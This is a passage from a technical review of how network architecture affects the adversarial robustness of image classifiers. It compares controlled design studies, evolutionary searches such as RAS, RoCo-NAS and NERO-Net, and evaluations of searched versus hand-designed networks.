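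In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) derived 18 design guidelines under fixed parameter budgets. Many of the same researchers then looked for a rule that would also work for networks with more stages in *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They sampled networks with three to six stages and trained them on ImageNet. For each network, they divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaged this ratio over all stages except the last. The most robust tenth had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for the standard ResNet-50.

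The two rules partly agree. The smallest design of Huang, Lu and colleagues, built from ordinary WRN blocks, has 80 channels in its first stage and 224 in its second. Its ratio is (80/14 + 224/14)/2 ≈ 10.9, inside the range that Peng and colleagues found on another dataset. But Huang, Wang and colleagues improved robustness while moving further from the recommended range, from a ratio of 58 in WRN-34-12 to 96 in WRN-34-R, so the ratio can't be the only thing that matters. All three groups favour a small last stage, although Peng and colleagues took this from the earlier work and left that stage out of their formula.

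### Layer order and convolutions inside the block

Cell-based searches vary the inside of the block, but they usually fix the order of convolution, normalisation and activation. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared post-activation, the original ResNet order, in which activation follows convolution, with pre-activation, in which normalisation and activation come first. Pre-activation made the basic WRN block substantially more robust. In the bottleneck block, which places a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, it made little difference except for a small gain in large networks.

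They next improved the bottleneck block one step at a time in a very large network. All five versions need about 39 billion operations per image and have 262 to 270 million parameters.

| Block, with pre-activation | PGD-20, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Basic: two 3×3 convolutions | 56.78% |
| Bottleneck | 57.49% |
| Bottleneck with four parallel convolutions | 57.50% |
| The same, with eight convolutions in a hierarchy | 59.48% |
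| The same, with channel reweighting | 60.48% |

The total gain of 3.7 points can't come from size or computation. More than half of it came from the hierarchy, which splits the channels into groups and connects the groups' convolutions to one another. The design of the repeated block therefore matters, but a search in the DARTS space could not have chosen this hierarchy because the DARTS operation list has no such convolution.

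The last step uses squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that averages each channel over the image, passes the averages through two small layers and multiplies every channel by the result. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the standard module lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.62 points and helped only when they added a skip connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that the standard module did help. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier experiment using only a reduction ratio of 16. This ratio sets how narrow the small layers are.

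Their own results don't support this explanation. In WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.88 points at a ratio of 4 and by 0.40 at a ratio of 16, and lowered it only at 32 and above. The two groups found opposite effects at the same ratio, but they also used different blocks, training losses and network sizes (27 million parameters against 265 million), any of which could explain the disagreement.

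### Activation functions and normalisation

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and smooth alternatives such as SiLU may give adversarial training more useful gradients. SiLU multiplies each input by its sigmoid. Peng and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-50 and raised its ImageNet accuracy under ten-step PGD, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, from 30.59% to 34.07%.

On smaller datasets, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the training recipe. After 100 passes of TRADES training, ReLU did at least as well as three smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size. SiLU did better when they trained for 400 passes and averaged the weights over time. The smooth functions also lost their advantage if weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, was applied to the scaling and shifting parameters of batch normalisation. A search that added SiLU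 to its operation list and scored candidates after a few passes could therefore reject it for reasons that would not apply to the fully trained network.

Peng and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions with a fixed shape over ones whose shape is learned. This holds at 4/255, where SiLU beat its learned version by 0.31 points, but at 8/255 the learned version was ahead by 0.72. They also tested blocks with fewer activation functions, which some newer designs use. Removing the first of the three in each block lowered accuracy at 4/255 by 0.25 points, while removing the last lowered it by 3.54.

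The supplement to the published version of *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares batch normalisation with group and instance normalisation, which both use statistics from a single image. Group normalisation pools several channels, and instance normalisation treats each channel separately.

| Normalisation | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet | Clean, Tiny-ImageNet |
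|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 51.43% | 16.25% | 42.09% |
| Group | 51.23% | 13.01% | 30.99% |
| Instance | 49.34% | 8.18% | 17.25% |

Batch and group normalisation perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, batch normalisation does best because the networks with other types of normalisation learned the task less well. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, 39% were still classified correctly after it with batch normalisation, 42% with group normalisation and 47% with instance normalisation. Larger convolutions were not generally better on small images in a comparison of 64 combinations of sizes from 3×3 to 9×9.

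### Four changes to ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues combined their rules by changing ResNet-50 in four steps. At each step they trained the network on ImageNet three times, using single-step adversarial training.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 million | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| With new depths and widths | 25.8 million | 57.85% | 33.87% |
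| With a new stem | 25.9 million | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 million | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| With SiLU | 26.2 million | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The stem, the first part of the network, shrinks the image before the blocks process it. The new stem has 96 channels instead of 64 and shrinks the image less abruptly. The standard deviations of robust accuracy were at most 0.31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the steps.

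Peng and colleagues' new ResNet-50 has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, compared with the usual 3, 4, 6 and 3. They matched the networks by parameters, not computation, so part of the gain from the first step may again come from additional computation. The switch to SiLU avoids this problem because it leaves the convolutions unchanged.

The benefits also overlap. Peng and colleagues tested the changes to the stem, the module and the activation function separately. Those gains and the gain from the new depths and widths add up to 12.8 points, but all the changes together gave 9.1. Huang, Lu and colleagues found a similar overlap under AutoAttack, with about 3 points from the block, 2.5 from depth and width, and 3.5 or a little more from both.

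### Comparison with searched cells

Huang, Lu and colleagues combined their block and scaling rule in a family of networks called RobustResNets. They compared the smallest RobustResNet with networks built from searched cells, which they enlarged to about 5 billion operations. They trained all the networks with TRADES for 100 epochs and averaged the AutoAttack results over three runs.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
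|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large, enlarged | 33.3 million | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5 million | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 million | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 54.42% | 26.75% |

On CIFAR-10, RobustResNet-A1 beat AdvRush by 1.5 points and WRN-28-10 by 2.8, while AdvRush beat RACL by about 1.5 points. These gaps are larger than the 0.8 points separating P-DARTS, RACL and AdvRush in the retest by Ou and colleagues, but the networks in that retest used about a tenth of the computation and ordinary PGD training. The comparison with RobustResNet-A1 also favours that network, because Huang, Lu and colleagues developed it with this training recipe, whereas the cells came from searches with smaller networks and other settings.

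In the controlled experiments by Peng and colleagues, a modified WRN-28-10 performed about as well as AdvRush when both were trained with TRADES. It scored 52.10% with 37 million parameters, and AdvRush scored 52.08% with 33 million. Peng and colleagues also report much larger leads over searched cells, but those come from networks they trained with a million additional generated images.

The gain from the new architecture also varies with the training method. The next table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 before and after all the changes. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

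| Training | Original | Modified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | 0.51 |
| With a million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |

Huang, Lu and colleagues likewise found the largest gain with ordinary adversarial training. RobustResNet-A1 led WRN-28-10 under PGD-20 by 5.2 points with that method, 2.8 with TRADES and 1.7 with MART. A good architecture and a good training loss may partly solve the same problem. The dataset also matters. After ordinary adversarial training, the changes to ResNet-50 added 9.2 points on ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but only 1.0 on CIFAR-10, at 8/255. Small differences between cells on CIFAR-10 may therefore be poor predictors of differences on larger images.

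### Transformers and newer networks

Many image transformers begin by cutting the image into non-overlapping patches, usually with a single convolution. Peng and colleagues tested this kind of stem in ResNet-50. With 4×4 patches, accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 was 31.68%. Increasing the overlap between patches steadily raised it to 33.20%.

Peng and colleagues' comparisons with complete transformers mainly show how much the training recipe matters. After single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 30.43% under the same attack, a small Swin transformer 18.49%, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with many features taken from transformers, 10.51%. With its own recipe, ConvNeXt-T reached 41.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for ResNet-50 after ordinary adversarial training. The modified ResNet-50 scored 44.14% and XCiT-S12, a transformer of the same size,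 41.78%, but the transformer's result came from another paper that used different training. Peng and colleagues did not vary a transformer's depth or width, so these results can't show whether their rules apply to transformers.

The network that Ye and colleagues grew during training is consistent with the last-stage rule, since its early blocks ended up relatively wide. This is weak evidence, however, because guided growth added so little robustness.

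### What varying one factor can identify

Valentim and colleagues extend their objection to adversarial training to this line of work, and add that it mostly covers one family, residual networks. Huang, Wang and colleagues partly answer the second point. They also narrowed the last stage of VGG-11, which has no skip connections, and raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 39.84% to 40.65%. DenseNet-121 gained 0.2 points. These effects were in the same direction as in residual networks, but small.

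The objection to adversarial training is harder to answer. The same change to WRN-28-10 gains between 0.3 and 3.5 points, which shows how strongly architecture and adversarial training interact. Training the 125 depth combinations on clean images and attacking them with a small perturbation budget would show whether a small last stage also improves intrinsic robustness.

Both Huang groups argue that controlled experiments explain more than searches do. Huang, Wang and colleagues contrast their approach with "blind search", and Huang, Lu and colleagues say that a search treats the design as a black box and yields few insights. The argument is sound for a change such as replacing ReLU with SiLU, which alters only one thing, unlike the comparison of RobNet-free with RobNet-large.

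Depth and width are harder to isolate, because changing either one also changes the number of parameters, the amount of computation, or both. Good settings found separately also may not work well together. Huang, Wang and colleagues combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings, and none of the 25 networks was more robust than the one whose only change was a narrower last stage. Huang, Lu and colleagues found a rule for setting depth and width together only by varying both at a fixed amount of computation. That is already a small search over the outer structure.

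## Evolving whole networks without adversarial training

Evolutionary search can change a network's depth, widths, wiring and layer types all at once, whereas controlled experiments change a few features of a familiar network. Three groups have used evolutionary search to look for intrinsic robustness. They trained their candidate networks only on unaltered images, so adversarial training could not account for the results.

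### Free connections between unlike layers

In *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, Vargas and Kotyan (2019) blamed limited search spaces for the failure of earlier searches to find robust networks. Their method, Robust Architecture Search (RAS), builds networks from convolutions and dense layers. Dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, usually appear only at the end of an image classifier. RAS can also place one between two convolutions, send a layer's output to several other layers, and concatenate outputs.

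RAS keeps three populations: single layers, blocks made from those layers, and 25 networks made from the blocks. A mutation can change a layer's settings or add or remove a layer, block, or connection. Each network produces two children, with five random mutations each. A child competes only with the existing network that most resembles it in ten features, such as the number of blocks and the number of connections from dense layers to convolutions. This keeps the population varied because an unusual network doesn't compete with every other design.

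A network's fitness is its accuracy on clean images plus its accuracy on 2,812 adversarial examples. Vargas and Kotyan made these examples in advance by attacking two ordinary networks and two defended ones. L0 attacks, which can change between one and ten pixels by any amount, produced 59% of them. The rest came from L-infinity attacks, which can change every pixel but only up to a limit, set between 1 and 10 levels. To save computation, the program trained candidates on only 1,000 images in nine generations out of ten.

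Vargas and Kotyan used the same objective in two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Search | Clean error, accuracy as the only goal | Adversarial error, accuracy as the only goal | Clean error, both goals | Adversarial error, both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepArchitect | 11% | 79% | 25% | 75% |
| SMASH | 4% | 89% | 23% | 82% |
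| RAS | 17% | 47% | 18% | 42% |
| RAS, convolutions only | – | – | 25% | 45% |

Adding robustness to the goal lowered the adversarial error by only 4 to 7 points. But even with accuracy as its only goal, RAS had an adversarial error 32 points lower than DeepArchitect's and 42 points lower than SMASH's. This fits the claim that the search space matters, although the search strategies and training also differed. Restricting RAS to convolutions raised its adversarial error by only 3 points, to 45%, so the free mixing of layer types explains little of the gap.

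The final network has four dense layers between convolutions, and each maps its input into a higher-dimensional space. Vargas and Kotyan connect this to Cover's theorem, which concerns how such mappings make classes easier to separate with a flat boundary. But robustness also requires the boundary to lie far from the training images. Vargas and Kotyan did not test their explanation by removing the dense layers and retraining.

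Kotyan and Vargas also write that their network rivals adversarially trained ones, but their results don't include any adversarially trained networks. In a July 2020 revision, they removed the claim from the results section but kept it in the abstract.

### The search space of RoCo-NAS

In *RoCo-NAS* (2021), Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues likewise attribute the failure of other searches to limited search spaces. They took their space from NSGA-Net, an earlier evolutionary search for accurate networks. A network in this space has three phases in a fixed order. Each phase has up to six nodes, and every node applies a 3×3 convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. The program chooses the number of nodes and their connections separately for each phase.

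Valentim and colleagues, who later developed NERO-Net, cite RoCo-NAS in their introduction as an example of a cell-based space with a fixed backbone, but omit it from the list of cell-based methods in their review of related work. Although the backbone is fixed, the three phases can have different designs, so the space is cell-free in the sense used for RobNet-free. It is also narrow, because the search can't choose the operations or connect nodes in different phases.

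The formula that Geraeinejad and colleagues give for the size of the space is

3 × 2^(6×5/2 + 1) = 3 × 2¹⁶ = 196,608

Multiplying the number of wirings per phase by the number of phases gives the wrong size for the RoCo-NAS search space. Each phase has its own wiring, so the correct total is (2¹⁶)³ = 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. This is about 4,000 times smaller than the DARTS space, so RoCo-NAS did not overcome the problem of limited search spaces by using a larger one. Geraeinejad and colleagues also do not report the robustness of any network from another space.

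*ResNet-GA* (Wang, Liao and Liu, 2026), a more recent search, fixes only part of the structure. It evolves the residual blocks in each stage of a ResNet-like network, with separate adaptations for each dataset and type of attack.

RoCo-NAS searches for networks with low error on clean images, low error on 9,791 stored adversarial examples, and little computation. Geraeinejad and colleagues made the examples by attacking DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet and VGG-16, using L0 attacks for about two thirds of them. The search ran for 20 generations with a population of 40 and kept candidates that no other candidate beat on all three objectives. As a control, they ran the same search without the robustness objective.

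Among the networks that needed the least computation, the one from the full search classified 82.15% of the stored examples correctly, and the one from the control 75.77%. The full search also produced networks that were up to eight times larger and more accurate on clean images (95.80% against 92.80% for this pair). Geraeinejad and colleagues therefore compared two networks of nearly equal size:

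| Search | Parameters | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and computation | 3.27 million | 50.96% | 26.55% |
| With robustness added | 3.13 million | 56.56% | 33.78% |

This is better evidence than the scores on stored examples, because the attacks used each network's own gradients and network size can't explain the difference. But it covers only one pair of networks, without their clean accuracies. Geraeinejad and colleagues call the PGD attack weak. Its budget was 1, presumably 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget.

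### Why stored examples are a weak test

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that introduced RACL) uses "transferability" to mean an adversarial example's effectiveness against other networks. A stored example's perturbation worked against another network, so the example relies on transferability and may fail where a direct attack would succeed.

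In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker who knows the signs of the n weights can shift the output by εmn, where m is their average size. Suppose the attacker uses the signs from another model, and these match for a share p of the inputs. If the matching and non-matching weights have the same average size, the shift is

εmn · (2p − 1)

If 60% of the signs match, the transferred attack has a fifth of the effect of a direct one, and if half match, it has none. A network can therefore pass the test because its gradients differ from those of the source networks, even if it is just as sensitive to an attack designed for it.

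This is a particular problem for RAS, which rewards unusual combinations of layers. Its networks may make few errors on the stored examples because they resemble ResNet less than networks from other searches do. The final scores also appear to come from the same 2,812 examples that guided the search, so the search could have overfit to them.

Such a test can be easy to pass. The control networks from RoCo-NAS were selected without considering robustness and trained only on clean images, yet they classified 76% to 80% of the stored examples correctly. ABanditNAS likewise did far better on examples computed on AdvRush than under AutoAttack. Valentim and colleagues consider stored examples an insufficient substitute for attacking each candidate directly, and add that it is unclear how Kotyan and Vargas validated their final network.

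### The search space of NERO-Net

Valentim and colleagues object to adversarial training during the search. They also object to cell-based search spaces with a fixed backbone, because these prevent new wiring patterns from emerging. NERO-Net therefore combines standard training with a less constrained search space.

The search extends Fast-DENSER, a program that evolves both a sequence of layers and their settings. A grammar, a set of rules for what each part may contain, defines the valid networks:

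- an optional 3×3 convolution at the start;
- between 1 and 30 feature units, which do most of the processing;
- an optional pooling unit;
- up to five dense layers, followed by a final layer that outputs the class probabilities.

Each feature unit is either a macro-node or a transition block. A macro-node is a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution. A transition block is a 1×1 convolution followed by average or maximum pooling, which halves the height and width of the feature map. The program gives each unit between 16 and 256 filters and either ReLU or SiLU activation. It can vary depth, width and the position of each halving, all of which a cell-based search usually fixes.

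A feature unit can receive input from one or more of the five units before it. In the original Fast-DENSER, the inputs had to include the immediately preceding unit, so the network always contained a chain through every layer. Valentim and colleagues removed this requirement. If a mutation leaves a unit with no outgoing connection, the program connects it to a randomly chosen later unit within range. Once five earlier units are available, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible sets of inputs, so a network with 20 feature units has more than 10²⁴ possible wirings, before counting different filters or activation functions.

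The search space is still limited, even though it does not repeat cells. Every macro-node has the same two convolutions in the same order, with normalisation and activation before each. The operation list is shorter than that of DARTS and does not include attention.

In each generation, the program creates four children from one parent. A run lasts 100 generations and so evaluates 400 candidates, although some differ only in training time or other training settings. Valentim and colleagues ran the search five times, for 2,000 evaluations in total. They started from a network that NSGA-Net had found, plus mutated copies of it, rather than from random networks. Earlier tests had suggested that this network resists FGSM to some degree.

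Each candidate could train for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most, so one run needed at most 200 hours of training. With seven-step adversarial training, the same number of passes over the training data would take roughly eight times as long.

### The fitness function

The fitness of a candidate combines its clean accuracy C with its accuracy A under FGSM at 8/255. A counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack:

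F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A)

This is a weighted harmonic mean. Valentim and colleagues set β to 4, which gives clean accuracy a weight of 16/17 and FGSM accuracy a weight of 1/17. The best candidate in the five runs had C = 0.8749 and A = 0.3325, so its fitness was

17 × 0.8749 × 0.3325 / (0.8749 + 16 × 0.3325) = 4.945 / 6.195 ≈ 0.798

Robustness still matters despite its small weight, because a harmonic mean falls steeply when either value approaches zero. A network with 90% clean accuracy and 5% FGSM accuracy would have a fitness of only 0.45. Once FGSM accuracy is higher, clean accuracy matters more. At the values of the best candidate, one point of clean accuracy raises fitness as much as about 2.3 points of FGSM accuracy.

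At the start of each run, fitness was just clean accuracy. The program switched to the combined formula after the population's average fitness reached 0.80, which took up to 29 generations. The best candidate's fitness usually dropped sharply at the switch because the early networks had low FGSM accuracy.

The program also penalised any network that put more than 90% of the images in one class. Such a network classifies few images correctly, but an attack rarely changes its answer, so A can be close to 1. A network that always chose the same class would have C = 0.1, A = 1 and a fitness of 0.106. A network with 90% clean accuracy needs an FGSM accuracy of only about 0.7% to match that, so the penalty is useful mainly when the other candidates have almost no resistance to the attack.

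Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because they expected stronger attacks to leave evolution nothing to select for. That is plausible at 8/255 but not at 1/255, where the best network in NAS-Bench-201 still classified more than half of the images correctly under APGD after standard training. They could have used PGD at 1/255 to guide the search without much extra computation. PGD-20 on the 3,500 images used for scoring takes 70,000 gradient computations, about 3% of the 2.15 million needed for 50 passes over the 43,000 training images.

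Standard training also doesn't completely isolate the architecture's effect. The program evolved the batch size, optimiser and learning rate together with the network, so a candidate could gain fitness through better training settings. Valentim and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, evolved training settings measurably changed the adversarial accuracy of a fixed architecture.

### Links across resolution changes

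The best network has 13 macro-nodes, seven transition blocks and four dense layers before the final one. About half of its feature units use ReLU and half use SiLU. Some macro-nodes take input from macro-nodes before the nearest transition block, so information can bypass a change of resolution.

The DARTS space has such links too, but only in fixed places, where the cell after a reduction cell takes one of its inputs from the cell before the reduction cell. Evolution can place these links elsewhere and choose how many to include. The transition blocks probably also lie on different branches, because a 32×32 feature map shrinks to a single position after five halvings, and seven blocks could not follow one another unless the network enlarged the feature map in between.

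NERO-Net thus found a pattern that a repeated cell with a fixed backbone excludes. Valentim and colleagues did not remove the links and retrain the network, so it is unknown whether the pattern contributes to robustness.

### Comparison with the starting network

Valentim and colleagues trained the evolved network and the NSGA-Net seed from scratch ten times each, with identical settings. Standard training lasted 350 epochs, and adversarial training with seven-step PGD lasted 200. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm, which measures the perturbation's Euclidean length. All figures except clean accuracy are computed only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

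| Attack | Seed, standard training | Evolved, standard training | Seed, adversarial training | Evolved, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.55% | 93.47% | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| L-infinity: FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| L-infinity: PGD-20 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| L-infinity: AutoAttack | – | – | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| L2: single step | 54.99% | 58.35% | 76.25% | 77.88% |
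| L2: PGD-20 | 0.28% | 8.69% | 64.45% | 72.83% |
| L2: two attacks from AutoAttack | – | – | 60.79% | 70.98% |

After standard training, the evolved network beat its seed by 8 points under FGSM. It still led when all test images were counted, with 44.76% against 37.97%. But PGD-20 reduced both networks' accuracy to about zero, and Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that calling the evolved network robust would be misleading.

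The network found by the search resists FGSM, which takes one large step, better but is hardly more robust to attacks that take many small steps. A single step is more likely to miss adversarial examples when the loss curves strongly, so the higher FGSM score may reflect more curvature, whereas AdvRush selects for less.

After full training, the search's fitness formula gives 0.885 for the evolved network, almost the same as the seed's 0.883, because the gain under FGSM barely outweighs the loss of 2 points in clean accuracy. During the search, FGSM accuracy had risen by more than 18 points between the early and late generations. Some of that rise may have come from networks that learned more within the time limit, or from the evolved training settings.

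The L2 results after standard training are more encouraging. The evolved network scored 8.69% under PGD-20 and the seed scored 0.28%, a difference far larger than the variation between training runs. This is the study's best evidence for intrinsic robustness, but the score is low, and Valentim and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the networks with standard training.

Adversarial training reversed the order under L-infinity attacks. The seed led by 6.7 points under AutoAttack, or by 40.0% to 34.0% across all test images. So a network that is more robust than another under FGSM after standard training can be less robust after adversarial training, even though those two scores have a high rank correlation in NAS-Bench-201. Valentim and colleagues say the relationship between the two kinds of robustness remains unclear.

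Under L2 attacks, the evolved network led by 10.2 points, or by 59.7% to 51.6% over all images. The L2 test used only the two versions of APGD, but AutoAttack's other two attacks had lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points in the L-infinity test, so leaving them out probably made little difference. Valentim and colleagues describe the result as robustness to several threats and argue that it compensates for the weaker L-infinity result.

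The difference in budgets could also explain these results. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each one by about 2.3 levels, while the L-infinity attacker can change every value by 8. The evolved network may be better at resisting small perturbations and worse at resisting large ones. An L-infinity test at 2/255 would help show whether the results depend on the size of the perturbation or on the norm.

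### Size and training settings as explanations

The evolved network has 26.72 million parameters and the seed has 3.37 million. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needs more data and time to converge under adversarial training, and that the settings they used for both networks may suit smaller ones better.

Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since WRN-28-10 is even larger and reached about 48% accuracy under AutoAttack after ordinary adversarial training. After adversarial training, the evolved network's clean accuracy was within a percentage point of the seed's, so it had learned the classification task.

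The network could still have failed to fit the adversarial examples. Comparing robust accuracy on training and test images would help settle this. If both were low, longer training might help, as Valentim and colleagues suggest. If accuracy was high on the training images but low on the test images, the network overfitted, and longer training would probably make the overfitting worse. A drop in robust accuracy like the one between WRN-34-12's best and last checkpoints could explain part of the gap between the seed and the evolved network.

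The distribution of the parameters may matter more than their number. The evolved network has four dense layers, each of which can have up to 2,048 outputs. At that width, the three connections between them would contain 12.6 million weights, but Valentim and colleagues don't give the actual widths. If much of the network's capacity is near the output, the design conflicts with the finding that a small last stage makes residual networks more robust. Training a version with a smaller classifier would test whether that finding applies here.

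The second explanation, unsuitable training settings, remains possible because learning rate and weight decay can affect robustness, and Valentim and colleagues did not tune them for either network. A fair test would tune both networks equally, since better settings might help the seed just as much.

### Searches driven by language models

Language models can also propose whole networks by writing the code that defines them. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, asked a language model for new convolutional networks and repeatedly fine-tuned it on the successful ones. Over 22 rounds, the networks' average accuracy after one training pass through CIFAR-10 rose from 28.1% to about 50%. A filter rejected code too similar to earlier examples, and 455 new architectures entered the training data. Khalid and colleagues scored the networks on clean images only.

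Other searches of this kind also leave out adversarial attacks. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) lists an open-ended search that reached 95.31% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 candidates, compared with 94.37% for the best network in NAS-Bench-201. *LLM-NAS* (2025) measures accuracy and speed.

*Large Language Model Assisted Adversarial Robustness Neural Architecture Search* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the only known language-model search that aimed for adversarial robustness. The search chose among networks in the existing NAS-Bench-201 data and did about as well as ordinary optimisation methods, so it provides no evidence about networks outside a cell-based space. *Evaluating and defending against adversarial attacks on LLM-generated LSTM Models* (2026) tests recurrent networks that a language model designed for financial forecasting, and reports that they were vulnerable.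 The attacks came after the design was complete and did not guide it.

### What open-ended evolution can show

An open-ended search could show that intrinsic robustness is achievable by finding just one network outside the cell-based spaces that has high accuracy under strong attacks after standard training. None of the three evolutionary searches has found one at the usual L-infinity budget. Their failure doesn't rule one out, because 2,000 evaluations cover almost none of NERO-Net's search space and FGSM may have misdirected the search.

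Showing that the freer space caused an improvement requires controls. The most direct one would keep the NERO-Net grammar but force the macro-nodes between transition blocks to repeat one design, with no links across resolution changes. If the restricted search did equally well with the same number of evaluations, the objection to cell-based spaces would be much weaker.

A second control would be to run the evolution on clean accuracy alone. Vargas and Kotyan did this, as did Geraeinejad and colleagues, and in RAS the robustness goal accounted for only 5 points of the network's lead over the others. NERO-Net has no such control, so its L2 advantage could come from the search space, evolution in general, or the network's larger size.

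Random search would separate the effect of the search space from that of the search strategy. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) shows how informative random search can be for clean accuracy. On the image task CIFARTile, it had an error of 11.28% after 160 evaluations in one space and 69.10% after 1,000 evaluations in another. For NERO-Net, five random searches of 400 candidates each would need at most 1,000 hours of training, the same limit as the original runs.

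The comparison should also control for size. Multiplying the seed's channel widths by about √(26.72/3.37) ≈ 2.8 would give it roughly as many parameters as the evolved network. If the widened seed also scored higher than the original seed under L2 attacks, size alone could explain the evolved network's gain, without the new wiring.

Valentim and colleagues fully trained only the best network from their five runs. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting independent evolutionary runs with medians, measures of spread and statistical tests. Training the winner of each run would show whether the search reliably finds networks with this combination of strengths and weaknesses. Valentim and colleagues plan to reduce the computation in future searches with training-free scores such as the one by Feng and colleagues. But that score is meant to predict robustness after adversarial training, so a search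 that used it would no longer target intrinsic robustness.

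## Comparisons of finished models

Attacking existing networks and comparing the results takes far less computation than a search or a controlled experiment. It also covers much larger networks than searches for robust cells have produced. But this evidence is observational, because existing networks differ in size, training and data as well as architecture, and nobody varied one of these while holding the others constant.

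### Searched and hand-made networks after standard training

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared five hand-designed networks (two ResNets, two DenseNets and VGG-16) with four to six searched ones on each of four datasets. Several of the searched networks, including DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS, repeat a cell. None of the networks were adversarially trained. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and PGD took ten steps.

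The table gives the highest accuracy in each group. Flowers-102 contains 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

| Dataset | FGSM, hand-made | FGSM, searched | PGD, hand-made | PGD, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.53% | 66.08% | 26.21% | 11.10% |
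| CIFAR-100 | 22.90% | 34.93% | 7.37% | 3.09% |
| Flowers-102 | 72.16% | 64.47% | 27.59% | 19.29% |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 61.89% | 59.56% | 10.46% | 6.48% |

Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that searched networks are more robust than hand-made ones to weak attacks on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger datasets and harder tasks. But the searched networks lead only under the weak attack. Under PGD, the best hand-made network is ahead on all four datasets, and on CIFAR-10 even the worst hand-made network (20.03%) beats the best searched one.

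The ImageNet result also depends on which networks are compared. DenseNet-169 gives the hand-made group its lead under FGSM, but the group averages 46.1%, against 55.2% for the searched networks. Unexpectedly, all eleven ImageNet networks are more accurate under APGD, the stronger attack, than under PGD. ResNet-18 scores 21.65% under APGD and 2.41% under PGD. Top-5 scoring may be the cause. If APGD stops working on an image once the highest-scoring class is wrong, the right class may still be in second place, and top-5 accuracy counts that as correct.

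The PGD scores on CIFAR-10 are surprisingly high for networks without adversarial training. DARTS scores 7.09% here but scored 0.12% under ten-step PGD in the paper that introduced RACL. Full AutoAttack would probably have brought every score close to zero, so the ranking may partly reflect how useful each network's gradients are to PGD.

### Random cells from the DARTS space

Devaguptapu and colleagues built networks from random cells in the DARTS space to find out whether the search space or the search methods were at fault. They also built ensembles by splitting the usual twenty cells among several small random networks, for example into twelve, six and two. They trained the members separately and combined their outputs with a small additional network. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs for the random designs.

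| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 97.03% | 7.09% | 6.10% |
| P-DARTS | 97.12% | 9.31% | 7.98% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 9.84% | 8.36% |
| Random cells | 95.57% | 14.47% ± 4.70 | 12.56% ± 4.16 |
| Ensembles of random cells | 93.77% | 21.68% ± 0.35 | 20.78% ± 0.39 |

Random cells did better than all three searched ones. The retests of robust searches lack this kind of control, although this comparison covers only standard training and searches that optimized clean accuracy. If ±4.70 is the standard deviation, the average of four runs has a standard error of 2.35 points, so the lead over PC-DARTS is about two standard errors.

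Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search space itself is not the source of the vulnerability. The results don't fully support this, because the random cells also scored lower under PGD than every hand-made network. The ensembles came close to the hand-made networks, but an ensemble differs from a single network in more than its choice of cells.

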